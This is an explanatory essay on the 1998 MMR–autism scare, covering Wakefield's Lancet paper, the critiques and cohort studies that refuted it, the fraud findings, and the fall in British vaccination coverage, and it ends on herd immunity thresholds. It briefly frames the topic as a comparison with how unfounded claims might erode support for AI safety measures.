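# The MMR–autism scare, the Minnesota measles outbreak, and whether false claims could suppress AI safety measures in the same way

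## What was claimed about the MMR vaccine, and how was it shown to be false?

The MMR–autism scare was a loss of public confidence in a childhood vaccine. It started in Britain in 1998 with a medical paper on twelve children and later spread to other countries. The paper's lead author, Andrew Wakefield, wrongly suggested that the vaccine might cause autism, a developmental condition that affects social communication. Many parents believed this or felt unable to rule it out, and some of them refused the vaccine. With fewer children protected, measles returned, first in Britain and later among Somali families in the US state of Minnesota.

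AI companies and governments are now putting measures in place to prevent harm from AI systems, and these measures can lose support too. If enough people believed a claim, made without good evidence, that a safeguard does harm, decision-makers might drop the safeguard, and the harm it prevented might follow. It is far from obvious whether this could happen as it did with MMR, because the claims, the evidence and the decision-makers are all different. The comparison therefore has to start with what happened with the vaccine.

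The MMR vaccine is a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, which children receive in two doses. Coverage, or uptake, is the share of children in a defined group who have had a given dose by a given age. An AI safety measure is a technical safeguard, company procedure or legal duty meant to reduce harm from AI systems. One example is training a model to refuse to help build a weapon. An unfounded safety claim is a claim that something is harmful, made without evidence that could support it, whether or not the speaker believes it. A claim can be unfounded before anyone has shown it to be false, as the claim about MMR was for about four years.

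### The paper and the press conference

Wakefield studied bowel disease at the medical school of the Royal Free Hospital in London. He had criticised measles vaccination before. In 1995 he and others published a paper suggesting a link between measles vaccine and bowel disease. They later quietly abandoned that claim, according to *Three Wakefield attacks that hit UK parents’ confidence in MMR* by Brian Deer, the British journalist who investigated Wakefield for The Sunday Times from 2003 onwards. Much of what the public knows about how the 1998 paper was made comes from Deer.

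The Lancet, a leading medical journal, published that paper on 28 February 1998. *Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (Wakefield, Murch and colleagues, 1998) described eleven boys and one girl, aged three to ten, who had apparently developed normally and then lost skills, including language. The children also had diarrhoea and abdominal pain. The doctors examined their bowels with an endoscope, took tissue samples, scanned their brains and tested their blood and urine. They reported chronic inflammation of the colon in eleven children and autism in nine. They wrote that the parents or physicians of eight of the children had linked the start of the behavioural problems with MMR vaccination. They reported that the average interval between the injection and the first symptom was 6.3 days, and the longest was 14.

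*The Lancet Paper* (Fitzpatrick, 2004) describes how the vaccine was supposed to cause autism. The weakened measles virus in the vaccine would inflame the bowel, the inflamed bowel would let toxic peptides (fragments of protein) leak into the blood, and the peptides would then reach the brain.

The authors had comparison groups for some of the laboratory work, with fourteen children for the urine test and five for the bowel tissue, but they had none for vaccination. They wrote, accurately, "We did not prove an association" between the vaccine and the syndrome. But their summary mentioned "possible environmental triggers", and most of the parents had named MMR as the trigger. They ended by noting that in most cases the symptoms had begun after MMR, and they called for more research on it.

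At the press conference Wakefield went much further. *Brian Deer's Sunday Times investigation* quotes him as saying "It's a moral issue for me" and that he could not support the combined vaccine until the issue was resolved. He wanted doctors to give separate vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella, a year apart. In *MMR vaccine and autism* (2010), Bedford and Elliman, two London specialists in child health, judged that this statement, which had no support in the research, set off the media interest.

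Even if everything in the paper had been true, it gave no reason to follow the advice to give single vaccines a year apart. Wakefield and his co-authors had not compared children who received the combined vaccine with children who received single ones. One boy in the series, child four, had received a single measles vaccine at fifteen months, and the paper reported that his development slowed afterward. Spacing the injections a year apart would also have left every child unprotected against at least one of the diseases for the two years between the first injection and the last. MMR coverage in Britain fell from 92% in 1995–96 to 80% in 2003–04.

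### What critics could see in 1998

To find out whether a vaccine raises the risk of autism, a researcher needs to count the children in four groups: vaccinated with autism, vaccinated without autism, unvaccinated with autism, and unvaccinated without autism. Wakefield and colleagues had a handful of children from the first group and none from the other three, so they could not have shown whether the vaccine raised the risk, however carefully they examined the twelve children.

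Some parents were bound to notice the first signs of autism soon after an MMR injection by coincidence, because children have their first dose early in the second year of life and parents often notice the signs in that same year. *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Madsen, Hviid and colleagues, 2002) later found a rate of autistic disorder of 7.7 per 10,000 among Danish eight-year-olds. At that rate, with 92% vaccine coverage and 700,000 births a year, about the British figure in the 1990s, roughly 500 vaccinated children from each year's births would turn out to be autistic. If their parents noticed the first signs at random points in the twelve months after the injection, the parents of about 19 would do so within 14 days, even if the vaccine had no effect. The assumption of random timing is crude, but Britain had introduced MMR in October 1988,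 so by 1998 there could easily have been more than a hundred such families. A clinic that attracted them would need to see only eight to report an apparent link.

Doctors made the point about selection at once. In a letter in the Lancet on 2 May 1998, Walker (1998), in *Autism, inflammatory bowel disease, and MMR vaccine*, called the material on MMR "anecdotal reporting of a biased sample" with no place in a peer-reviewed journal. In other letters in the same issue, Leonard Sinclair, and separately Peter Richmond and David Goldblatt, pointed out that the original paper had compared children's blood tests with the normal ranges for adults. The paper listed four children with low levels of IgA, an antibody, but Richmond and Goldblatt wrote that three of the four were normal by the correct ranges. They added that the swollen lymph tissue in the small bowel, presented in the paper as its most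 consistent finding, is common in healthy children. Ray Bhatt noted that the children's behaviour had changed at 12 to 21 months, before their gut symptoms appeared at 18 to 30 months, which fits poorly with the theory that the bowel disease causes the autism.

A. Rouse, a public health doctor in Wiltshire, wrote in a letter that he had found online a 48-page fact sheet that a firm of solicitors in King's Lynn had written for an autism society. Rouse suspected that some of the twelve children had reached the hospital by that route, in which case their parents' memories would be biased, and asked how the families had come to be in the study. Wakefield replied that he had agreed to help evaluate "a small number of these children" for the Legal Aid Board, the public body that paid for lawyers for people who could not afford them. He wrote that all the children had come through the normal channels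 and that "No conflict of interest exists." He conceded the mistake about the adult ranges but said it did not affect the conclusions.

Within a month of publication, a Medical Research Council panel of 37 researchers reviewed the evidence, found nothing to indicate a link and saw no reason to change vaccination policy, according to The Sunday Times' *How the MMR scare led to the return of measles* (2009).

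In 1998, nobody had a good study that gave evidence against a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Madsen and colleagues described the earlier research in 2002 as weak. It consisted of case series, comparisons of trends over time, and surveys taken at a single moment, and none of it had the statistical power to detect a link if one existed. Careful critics in 1998 could therefore say that Wakefield had no case for a link, but they could not yet say that they had disproved one. To a worried parent, that difference may have sounded like doubt.

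### Putting the claim to the test

Wakefield and colleagues had themselves written that if the vaccine caused the syndrome, cases might be expected to rise after 1988. Autism diagnoses did rise, but the timing did not fit. A 2001 British analysis found that autism increased among boys between 1988 and 1993, while the share of children who had MMR stayed about the same. In Denmark, which introduced the vaccine in 1987, diagnoses were still rare at the start of the 1990s and climbed only later. Such trends are suggestive at best, since many things change over a decade.

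A cohort study provides all four of the numbers that the twelve cases lacked. Researchers take a whole population of children, record who has the vaccine and when, follow everyone for years, and count the diagnoses among the vaccinated and the unvaccinated. Denmark is unusually well suited to this because researchers can use its national registers instead of relying on parents' memories. Every resident has a personal number that links the registers, general practitioners report each vaccination because the state pays them for it, and only specialists in child psychiatry enter a diagnosis of autism.

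Madsen and colleagues used these registers to follow all 537,303 children born in Denmark from 1991 to 1998. Of these, 82% had the vaccine, leaving a large comparison group of 96,648 who did not. A child counted as unvaccinated until the date of the injection and as vaccinated from then on. The researchers found 316 children with autistic disorder and 422 with other autistic-spectrum disorders. To check the diagnoses, a specialist reviewed the medical records of 40 of the children and confirmed autistic disorder in 37.

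Seventeen years later, two of the same researchers, Anders Hviid and Mads Melbye, repeated the study with new colleagues. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) followed 657,461 children born from 1999 to 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. None of these children had been in the earlier study. Critics of that study had argued that the vaccine might trigger autism only in susceptible children, an effect that a national average would hide. The researchers repeated the study to address this argument, and the new cohort had almost nine times as many autism cases, enough to look for harm in particular groups.

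Jain, Marshall and colleagues (2015), in *Autism Occurrence by MMR Vaccine Status Among US Children With Older Siblings*, addressed the same objection using American insurance records. Autism runs in families, so the younger siblings of autistic children are an obvious group to check for susceptibility. Of the 95,727 children in the study, 1,929 had an autistic older sibling. Of those, 6.9% were autistic, compared with 0.9% of the others.

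All these studies report a ratio, which is the rate of autism among vaccinated children divided by the rate among unvaccinated children, adjusted for differences such as age and sex. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 would mean twice the risk. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Study | Children compared | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
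|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | All, for autistic disorder | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) |
| Madsen and colleagues | All, for other autistic-spectrum disorders | 0.83 (0.65–1.07) |
| Hviid and colleagues | All, for any autism diagnosis | 0.93 (0.85–1.02) |
| Hviid and colleagues | First year after vaccination only | 0.96 (0.77–1.18) |
| Hviid and colleagues | Children at high risk from birth and parental factors | 1.06 (0.85–1.32) |
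| Jain and colleagues | Autistic older sibling, one dose, at age 2 | 0.76 (0.48–1.22) |
| Jain and colleagues | Autistic older sibling, two doses, at age 5 | 0.56 (0.30–1.04) |
| Jain and colleagues | No autistic older sibling, two doses, at age 5 | 1.09 (0.76–1.54) |

None of these results suggests harm. The figure for the first year after vaccination is the most relevant to the 1998 paper, because a vaccine that triggered regression within days should produce a cluster of diagnoses in the following months and years. Hviid and colleagues found no such cluster in any period they examined.

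Pooled analyses agree, but they partly reuse the Danish studies, so they add less independent evidence than they may appear to. *Vaccines are not associated with autism* (Taylor, Swerdfeger and Eslick, 2014) combined the case-control and cohort studies then available. Its pooled odds ratio for MMR from cohort studies, as quoted by Hviid and colleagues, was 0.84 (0.70–1.01), but this came from only two cohorts, one of them the first Danish study. The 2021 update of the Cochrane review of MMR vaccines bases its conclusion on the two Danish cohorts, which together included 1,194,764 children and gave a ratio of 0.93 (0.85–1.01). Independent support comes from Jain's study of American families and from case-control studies in Poland, Japan, Britain and the United States.

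The researchers did not assign the vaccine at random, so the two groups may differ in ways that nobody measured. For example, parents who have seen autism in an older child, or early signs of it in a younger one, may withhold the vaccine. Jain and colleagues found that 73% of children with an autistic older sibling had received a dose by age two, compared with 84% of the rest. Such avoidance puts extra autistic children into the unvaccinated group and lowers the ratio, which could in principle mask a small real harm.

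Madsen and colleagues had a good answer to the concern that avoidance of the vaccine was hiding a danger. Hardly any Danish parent had heard of a link with autism before 1998, so any danger should show up among children vaccinated in the early years of the study. For those vaccinated in 1991 and 1992, the ratio for autistic disorder was 1.00, though with a wide interval (0.59–1.70). Hviid and colleagues also found no increase, despite describing a bias in their data that makes the vaccine look worse than it is. They had the date of each diagnosis but not of the first symptoms, so a child who showed signs before the injection and was diagnosed afterwards counts as a vaccinated case.

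The results for small groups need more caution. In one of their analyses of children with autistic siblings, Hviid and colleagues had only five unvaccinated children with autism, and the confidence interval, 0.58 to 12.43, was too wide to be informative. They also found a lower rate of autism among vaccinated girls, 0.79 (0.64–0.97). This is not good evidence that the vaccine protects girls, because with some twenty subgroups in the analysis, one or two such results are likely to occur by chance.

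No study can show that a risk is exactly zero. The 2019 study's data rule out what parents had been led to fear, that the vaccine causes a large share of autism cases, but a very small effect remains possible. The upper end of the study's main confidence interval is 1.02. If about 1% of children are diagnosed with autism, as in that cohort, a true ratio of 1.02 would mean roughly two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated children. All statistical evidence leaves some uncertainty of this kind, including the evidence on every other vaccine, food and medicine. It can still be made to sound like an open question. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has done this since 2025 on its website, which now treats the link as uncertain, according to *Written Evidence (CVX0016)*, submitted to the British Parliament by van der Linden, Roozenbeek and colleagues.

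### Where the paper's pattern came from

Chance and a biased sample, rather than the vaccine, could explain much of why eight of the twelve families reported the same sudden change within two weeks of the injection. But Deer's investigation showed that the paper had also misreported the children's medical histories.

Two years before the paper appeared, Richard Barr, a solicitor in King's Lynn, hired Wakefield to help build a lawsuit against the vaccine's manufacturers. Wakefield charged £150 an hour and eventually received £435,643 plus expenses from public legal aid funds. He and Barr also obtained an initial £55,000 to pay for the research. Wakefield did not tell the Lancet about his fees or the research funding. In June 1997 he had also applied for a patent on products that included his own single measles vaccine, which could sell only if parents lost confidence in MMR. Deer reported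 the legal funding in February 2004, and the following month ten of the paper's thirteen authors, not including Wakefield, withdrew its interpretation.

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, then held the longest misconduct hearing in its history, 217 days between July 2007 and May 2010. The findings against Wakefield included four counts of dishonesty and eleven of research on children without ethical approval, according to *Libel* (2010), an article in the British Medical Journal (BMJ). The Lancet retracted the paper on 2 February 2010, and in May the GMC panel struck Wakefield off the medical register. It also struck off John Walker-Smith, the senior clinician on the study, but the High Court overturned that decision in 2012. The judge, Mr Justice Mitting, nevertheless ruled that the paper's statement about ethical approval was untrue.

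The Lancet retracted the paper because the children were not a consecutive series of referrals to the hospital, contrary to what the authors had stated, and because the study lacked ethical approval. Neither reason concerned whether the clinical findings were real. Deer investigated that by comparing the findings with the children's medical records, which lawyers had laid out in detail before the GMC panel. He published the comparison in January 2011.

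*How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed* (Deer, 2011) compares the twelve cases in Wakefield's paper with the children's records and reports that none matches fully. Of the nine children Wakefield reported as having regressive autism, three had no autism diagnosis and only one clearly had the regressive form. Five of the twelve "previously normal" children had records of developmental problems from before the injection. Child 11's hospital discharge summary put his first signs at thirteen months of age, a month before he had the vaccine. For child 1, Walker-Smith had noted that the boy was pale a week or so after the injection, and had put question marks beside "fever" and "delirious". Wakefield's paper omitted the question marks and listed delirium as the first behavioural symptom.

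The reported interval of 14 days also changed before publication. At the hospital, eleven families had blamed the vaccine, and the longest gap between vaccination and symptoms was four months. A draft that circulated six months before publication had nine families and a maximum gap of 56 days, while the published version had eight families and 14 days. Campaigners against the vaccine had sent many of the parents to Wakefield, so the parents' belief that MMR was to blame was closer to a reason they were in the study than to a finding.

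In *Wakefield's article linking MMR with autism was fraudulent*, published in the BMJ, the journal's editors Godlee, Smith and Marcovitch (2011) concluded that Wakefield had committed fraud. They rejected incompetence as an explanation because the discrepancies all led in the same direction. Wakefield denies any wrongdoing and has said that his co-authors produced the data and he only put them into tables and prose.

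Deer's strongest evidence is the discharge summaries and doctors' letters, which were written before the controversy began. His interview with one mother is weaker. She told him in 2003, from memory and years after the event, that her son's symptoms had begun about six months after the injection, not two weeks, and critics had objected to the original paper's reliance on memory too. The GMC found dishonesty about the funding and about how the children entered the study, but it did not try a charge of falsified results. The BMJ concluded from Deer's evidence that the paper was fraudulent.

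Wakefield's fraud is a separate issue from whether his claim was false. Even if he had copied every record accurately, his twelve cases could not have shown that the vaccine caused anything. The cohort studies showed that the claim was wrong, and the first of them appeared more than a year before Deer published anything about Wakefield.

### The 1992 withdrawal

British health officials had already acted on a well-founded warning about MMR. In September 1992 the Department of Health withdrew two brands of the vaccine after research linked them to extra cases of mumps meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain. The illness was short-lived, and much rarer after the vaccine than after mumps itself (Laurance, 2013, *Timeline*).

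The link between these two brands and meningitis had almost everything the 1998 claim lacked. Mumps virus was already known to cause meningitis, so nobody had to propose a new disease or a new route from the gut to the brain. Both brands contained the Urabe strain of weakened mumps virus, and another brand used a different strain, so researchers could compare them. The remedy also followed from the evidence. The department dropped the Urabe brands and kept vaccinating with the other one, so children lost no protection.

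The episode counts against the idea that the authorities would defend MMR whatever the evidence, because they stopped using two MMR products over a harm that was temporary and smaller than that of the disease. But it may also have made parents more likely to take a new warning about the same vaccine seriously six years later. Those who remembered 1992 had some reason to do so, and few could compare the evidence behind the two warnings.

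## Did the claim cause vaccination to fall in Britain?

MMR coverage in England fell by twelve percentage points between 1995–96 and 2003–04, and the Lancet published Wakefield's paper early in that decline. The timing alone does not show that the autism claim caused the decline. Coverage can fall because clinics keep worse records, or because parents stop worrying about a disease they have never seen. If the claim was responsible, parents should have avoided MMR but kept accepting other vaccines. The decline should also have come after parents heard the claim and been steepest where they heard it most.

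### Coverage year by year

For each year from April to March, the National Health Service (NHS) counts how many children had their first MMR dose by their second birthday. Doctors give that dose at about 13 months, so each figure mostly reflects what parents decided about a year earlier. The percentages below come from the Health and Social Care Information Centre's *NHS Immunisation Statistics, England* (2005), which gives regional figures from 1999–2000 onwards.

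| Children turning two in | First MMR dose due | MMR, England | MMR, London | Whooping cough, England | Events while the dose was due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | May 1994–Apr 1995 | 91.8 | – | 93.7 | |
| 1996–97 | May 1995–Apr 1996 | 91.5 | – | 94.2 | |
| 1997–98 | May 1996–Apr 1997 | 90.8 | – | 94.2 | |
| 1998–99 | May 1997–Apr 1998 | 88.3 | – | 94.1 | Lancet paper, February 1998 |
| 1999–2000 | May 1998–Apr 1999 | 87.6 | 80 | 93.8 | Little press coverage |
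| 2000–01 | May 1999–Apr 2000 | 87.4 | 79 | 93.6 | Little press coverage |
| 2001–02 | May 2000–Apr 2001 | 84.1 | 75 | 93.0 | New Wakefield paper and first press peak, early 2001 |
| 2002–03 | May 2001–Apr 2002 | 81.8 | 72 | 93.1 | Second press peak and dispute over the prime minister's son, early 2002 |
| 2003–04 | May 2002–Apr 2003 | 79.9 | 70 | 93.3 | |

The same clinics gave the MMR and whooping cough vaccines to the same children, and the same offices counted them. Whooping cough vaccine coverage fell by less than one percentage point after 1997–98, so failing clinics or bad records cannot explain the fall in MMR coverage. Parents also accepted a new vaccine during the scare. The NHS introduced a meningitis C vaccine in November 1999, and by 2003–04 its coverage at age two was 92.7%. MMR coverage fell by five to ten percentage points in all nine English regions between 1999–2000 and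 2003–04, not only in London, where coverage of every vaccine was already lower.

The timing is weaker evidence that the claim caused the fall. The first clear drop in coverage, of 2.5 percentage points, is in the figure for 1998–99. But fewer than a third of the children in that figure were due for MMR in or after February 1998, when Wakefield's paper came out, according to *Anatomy of a Health Scare*, a 2008 working paper by the economists Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth. Nearly all the children in the following year's figure were due after Wakefield's paper came out, but coverage fell by only another 0.7 points. If his paper had caused all of the first drop, the second should have been much larger. Some parents were probably refusing or postponing the vaccine before the paper appeared.

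The press paid little attention to the controversy at first. Anderberg and colleagues counted 15 articles about it on the BBC News website in all of 1998 and 1999, then 20 in one quarter in the spring of 2001. Attention peaked then and again in early 2002. Each peak followed a new paper by Wakefield and his collaborators, one claiming that MMR had never been properly tested for safety and the other reporting measles virus in the guts of autistic children. MMR vaccination coverage barely changed while there were few news reports, then fell by 7.5 points in three years. It was lowest among children due for the vaccine in about the year after the second peak.

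An official monitoring programme surveyed about 2,000 mothers a year on how safe they thought each vaccine was. The share who called MMR completely safe or only a slight risk fell and recovered along with vaccination coverage.

### The Swansea newspaper

A local newspaper campaign in Wales provides evidence closer to an experiment. In July 1997, seven months before the Lancet paper, the South Wales Evening Post began a run of stories against MMR. In three months it published five front-page lead stories, three opinion pieces and at least 18 other articles. The newspaper sold in and around Swansea and hardly anywhere else, so Mason and Donnelly's *Impact of a local newspaper campaign* (2000) could compare that area with the rest of Wales. The study covered children who turned two between July and September 1997, before the campaign could have had much effect, and children who turned two in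 the same months of 1998.

| Area | Before the campaign | After it began | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the newspaper sold | 91.0% of 1,417 children | 77.4% of 1,394 | −13.6 |
| Rest of Wales | 89.2% of 7,450 children | 86.8% of 7,738 | −2.4 |

Coverage in the newspaper's area therefore fell by 11 points more than in the rest of Wales, having started slightly higher. This extra fall took one year and was nearly as large as the whole national fall to 2003–04. The children in the second group were due their first dose in the summer of 1997. The Lancet paper could have put off only those parents who had still not had their children vaccinated by the following February, when the children were 17 to 20 months old. Mason and Donnelly also note that the national media were already taking considerable interest in possible harms from MMR in 1997. Suspicion of MMR therefore began before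 the paper, which gave it the authority of a leading medical journal.

Mason and Donnelly acknowledge that their kind of study cannot prove causation. They consider whether a real problem with the vaccine in Swansea might have led to both the stories and the refusals, and reject this because the vaccine had no such problem. The possibility that Swansea parents were already worried and the newspaper picked up on it is harder to rule out. But if so, their worry had not yet affected the vaccination rate, which was above the Welsh average when the newspaper's campaign began.

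A later paper, *The impact of the media on the decision of parents* (Walsh, Thomas and colleagues, 2014), reported a survey of parents in the same area from 2002, at the height of the controversy. Of 1,019 local children who had turned two the previous summer, 180 had received every routine vaccine except MMR, while only 38 had gaps in their other vaccinations. The researchers sent questionnaires to the parents of those 180 and to 360 parents who had accepted every vaccine. Among those who replied, 71% of the parents who had refused MMR and 39% of those who had accepted it said that newspapers had influenced them. After adjustment for education and family history, the odds of reporting media influence were about three times as high among refusers for newspapers and television, and seven times as high for the internet. Refusers were much less likely to report that a health visitor, a nurse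 who advises families at home, had influenced them.

These answers are weaker evidence than the comparison of areas. Only 37% of the refusers replied, compared with 67% of the accepters. Parents who had decided against the vaccine may also have looked for articles that agreed with them, or remembered such articles better. The two groups did not clearly differ in how many read the Evening Post (74% and 65%), but they did differ in how many of those readers said it had swayed them.

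### Which parents refused

Educated parents usually vaccinate their children more than others do, but with MMR this reversed. *Anatomy of a health scare* (Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth, 2011) found that coverage fell faster in areas where more parents had stayed in education past 18.

The economists followed 95 local health authorities from 1997 to 2005 and matched each one's vaccination coverage with survey data on the education and income of its adults. They compared each area with itself over time, so permanent differences between places such as inner London and rural Devon could not produce the result. In the 2008 version, they estimated that coverage among parents who had stayed in education until at least 19 started about seven percentage points above that of other parents. By 2001–2003 it was one to three points below, having fallen by about ten points more than coverage among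 other parents.

These estimates are extrapolations, because every area has some parents who are highly educated and some who are not. Anderberg and colleagues checked them against a survey of individual families with children born in England between September 2000 and August 2001. These children were due for MMR at the height of the scare. Educated mothers were 2.5 percentage points less likely than others to have accepted it, after adjustment for income and other characteristics. They were just as likely to have accepted most of the other vaccines. Mothers with older children were more likely to accept MMR, perhaps because they had seen a child have it without trouble.

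The two groups also reacted at different times. Educated parents began to turn away from MMR in the first two years, when the press was printing little about it. Parents with less education showed no significant change until after 2000, when coverage became heavy. Educated parents seem to have heard the claim early from some other source, and everyone else seems to have heard it later from newspapers and television. This is an inference from the dates, because the study did not measure what anyone had read or heard.

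The scare spread a little to other vaccines, although nobody was claiming that they caused autism. Educated parents became less likely to accept them, by about six or seven percentage points relative to other parents. To see whether these parents were losing interest in preventive medicine in general, the economists looked at cervical screening and found that uptake rose in areas with more education.

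Some children who missed MMR were still protected against measles, because private clinics sold separate vaccines at roughly £80 to £100 an injection. NHS figures leave these out. In the family survey, 5.3% of children had received a single measles vaccine, equivalent to about 45% of those whose parents had rejected MMR. Richer parents were much more likely to buy it. The exact share is uncertain because the survey relies on mothers' reports and shows higher MMR uptake than the official count. Even so, the fall in MMR coverage overstates the number of children left unprotected against measles, perhaps by a lot.

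### "Balanced" reporting

On 3 February 2002 the BBC broadcast "How safe is MMR?", a television programme focused on Wakefield's latest research. Reporters were also asking whether Prime Minister Tony Blair's youngest son, Leo, had received the vaccine. Blair, whose government was urging every parent to use it, said this was a private matter.

*Misleading media reporting?* (Lewis and Speers, 2003) analysed 561 newspaper, television and radio reports on MMR from 28 January to 15 September 2002. More than half appeared in the first month. A possible link with autism or a related bowel disease came up in 69% of the reports, while evidence that the vaccine was safe came up in 37%. Leo Blair, the prime minister's infant son, featured in 32%. Most parents were still choosing MMR, but the parents journalists quoted were five times as likely to speak against it as for it.

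Many reports did mention both sides. A typical sentence said that ministers insisted the vaccine was safe and that some doctors had linked it to autism. Both halves were accurate, but the sentence omitted that several research teams had by then looked for the link and not found it. It also presented the dispute as one between politicians and doctors, when most doctors and researchers agreed with the ministers. General reporters wrote most of these stories, and science or medical correspondents wrote only 20%, according to *Journalists and jabs* (Speers and Lewis, 2004), a second article on the same research.

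Lewis and Speers also commissioned two surveys of about 1,000 adults each, in April and October 2002. By October, 53% thought there was equal evidence on both sides. Fewer than one in four knew that the evidence pointed to no link. Seventy per cent remembered that the prime minister had declined to say whether his son had been vaccinated. In the study by Walsh and colleagues, a Swansea parent who had accepted MMR asked, "Are the Blairs not prepared to take the risk?"

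The public's understanding of the evidence matched the news coverage, and most people probably got it there. But Lewis and Speers had no survey from before the coverage began and no group of people who had missed it, so they could not measure how many people changed their minds because of it. No study has isolated the effect of the dispute over Leo Blair either.

Being unsure about the evidence also did not usually mean refusing the vaccine. About half of adults thought the evidence was evenly balanced, yet four in five toddlers received MMR. *Parents' champions vs. vested interests*, a study of 72 British parents in 18 focus groups, helps explain this. The parents generally did not find the case against MMR convincing, but they felt unable to dismiss the mothers and fathers who said the vaccine had harmed their children. Parents in that position could decide either way, and most had their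 children vaccinated.

### Why the effect was small in the United States

The Lancet paper was available worldwide, but the loss of confidence was largely British. According to Speers and Lewis, accusations against MMR in the United States, Sweden and Germany did not substantially reduce national vaccination rates.

The claim did have some effect in America. Chang (2018), in *Information, education, and health behaviors*, compared uptake of MMR with that of other vaccines and found that MMR uptake fell in the years immediately after the claim, with some spillover onto the others. A 2021 study by Matt Motta and Dominik Stecula, summarised by van der Linden and colleagues, looked for signs of suspicion. It found that negative news about MMR increased after 1998, as did reports of suspected injuries from it to the national monitoring system. The researchers used the vaccine against Hib, a bacterium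 that causes meningitis, as a placebo test and found neither increase. Reports of injuries are an indirect measure of belief, though, since lawyers and campaigners can encourage people to file them.

American MMR coverage hardly changed compared with Britain's. *A nice empirical study of vaccine risk communication*, a 2010s blog post by the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies public attitudes to risk, reported that American coverage had been over 90% for more than a decade.

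One likely reason is that American children must show proof of vaccination or immunity before they start school, while British parents could refuse without penalty and without asking anyone. An American parent with a vague doubt had to act on it, for example by applying for an exemption, and a vague doubt is often too weak for that. The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because American surveys measure coverage among toddlers, who are years away from school. The United States also had no equivalent of the campaigns for single vaccines in The Sun and the Daily Mail, or of the argument about the prime minister's son. Nobody has separated these influences, but the contrast shows that the paper alone was not enough to cause a fall as large as Britain's.

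### Other explanations

Vaccination coverage moved up and down within about one percentage point between 1992–93 and 1997–98, according to figures that a health minister gave to the UK Parliament. It fell from 91.6% in 1992–93 to 90.8% the next year, and from 91.9% in 1995–96 to 90.8% in 1997–98. The second drop could suggest that coverage was already declining before 1998, but it looks like part of the same variation, and no change in those years resembles the later fall.

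The sociologist Bellaby (2003), in *Communication and miscommunication of risk*, argued that it was a mistake to think the media led the public. In his view, parents were already inclined to avoid any possible risk to their own child, and the way officials behaved confirmed their suspicions. For years the government had wrongly denied that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") endangered people who ate beef. The chief medical officer then refused to offer single vaccines on the NHS because six injections instead of two would leave more children with an unfinished course. This was a reasonable argument, but Bellaby thought many parents heard it as an insult to their competence.

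Educated parents reacted before the heavy press coverage began, which supports Bellaby on one point. Bedford and Elliman add that few people remembered how serious measles could be, and that many health professionals wavered in their support for the vaccine or stayed out of the public argument.

These conditions probably made the fall larger, but they do not explain why it began when it did or why it was largely confined to MMR. Memories of measles had been fading for years while coverage stayed at 91%. Parents had also forgotten diphtheria but kept vaccinating against it. Distrust over BSE would have applied to the new meningitis vaccine as much as to MMR. These conditions made parents receptive to a warning about MMR, and Wakefield and the newspapers gave them one.

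Britain had been through a worse vaccine scare in the 1970s, when publicity about possible brain damage turned parents against the whooping cough vaccine. Uptake fell from 81% to 31%, a drop of 50 points, compared with 12 for MMR. Bedford and Elliman point out that parents in the 1970s could refuse the whooping cough component and still have their child given the rest of the vaccine, whereas parents who refused MMR had to pay for single vaccines or leave the child unprotected against three diseases. This suggests that the refusal to provide single vaccines on the NHS, which angered many parents, may also have kept more of them with MMR. The comparison is loose, because the two scares were a generation apart and differed in other ways.

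### How much of the fall the claim explains

Children who turned two in 1997–98 were due for MMR before the Swansea campaign and the Lancet paper, and their coverage was 90.8%. Coverage then fell by 10.9 points to a low of 79.9%. Over the same years, coverage fell by 0.9 points for whooping cough and 1.8 for diphtheria. If MMR would otherwise have followed those vaccines, the scare accounts for between 9.1 and 10.0 points of the fall. If the scare also caused the small declines in coverage for the other vaccines, as Anderberg and colleagues think likely, that estimate is too low and the true figure is nearer 11.

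So the claim and its publicity probably explain nine to eleven of the twelve points. England had about 580,000 births a year, so this is roughly 50,000 to 65,000 children in the worst year, some of whom had single vaccines instead. The 1998 paper alone explains much less. Coverage had fallen by only 3.4 points by 2000–01, and part of that came from parents who had made up their minds before the paper appeared. More than two-thirds of the fall came later, among children who were due for the vaccine while Wakefield was publishing further claims and the national press was covering them heavily.

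## How does a fall in vaccination lead to an outbreak?

In 2003–04 one in five English two-year-olds had not had the MMR vaccine, but measles stayed fairly rare. Laboratories in England and Wales confirmed 438 cases in 2003 and 77 in 2005. The large outbreaks came later, when coverage was recovering. This delay resulted from how measles spreads through a population in which most people, but not all, are immune.

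### The herd immunity threshold

Measles spreads through the air, and one infected person can infect nine out of ten close contacts who are not immune (Hani, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026, *Measles resurgence in England*). The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The usual figure for measles is 12 to 18, but it depends on how people live and meet as well as on the virus. A review cited by Plans-Rubió (2020) in *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* found values from 6 to 45 in Europe alone. The example below uses 15.

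Suppose that one case has enough contact with 15 people to infect them all, and that a share p of the population is immune. On average, the case then infects only 15 × (1 − p) of them. In general,

R = R0(1 − p)

where R, the effective reproduction number, is the average number of people a case infects given the immunity that already exists. If R is above 1, each round of infections is larger than the last and the outbreak grows. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out. The herd immunity threshold is the value of p that makes R exactly 1. Setting R0(1 − p) = 1 gives

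p = 1 − 1/R0

With R0 = 15, this is 14/15, or 93.3%. Fourteen of the fifteen contacts must be immune, so that the case infects only one.

Coverage has to be higher than this, because the vaccine fails in some people. Let c be coverage and E the share of vaccinated people whom the vaccine protects. If nobody has immunity from a past infection, the immune share is cE, and the coverage needed, as Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011) explain in *Herd Immunity*, is

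c = (1 − 1/R0)/E

If two doses protect 97% of children, about 96% of children need both doses to reach the threshold. If one dose protects 93%, the formula gives 100.4%, so a single dose could not reach the threshold even if every child had it. Lower effectiveness raises the required coverage. Plans-Rubió reports estimates of 94% and 95% for two doses, which would require coverage of 99% and 98% respectively.

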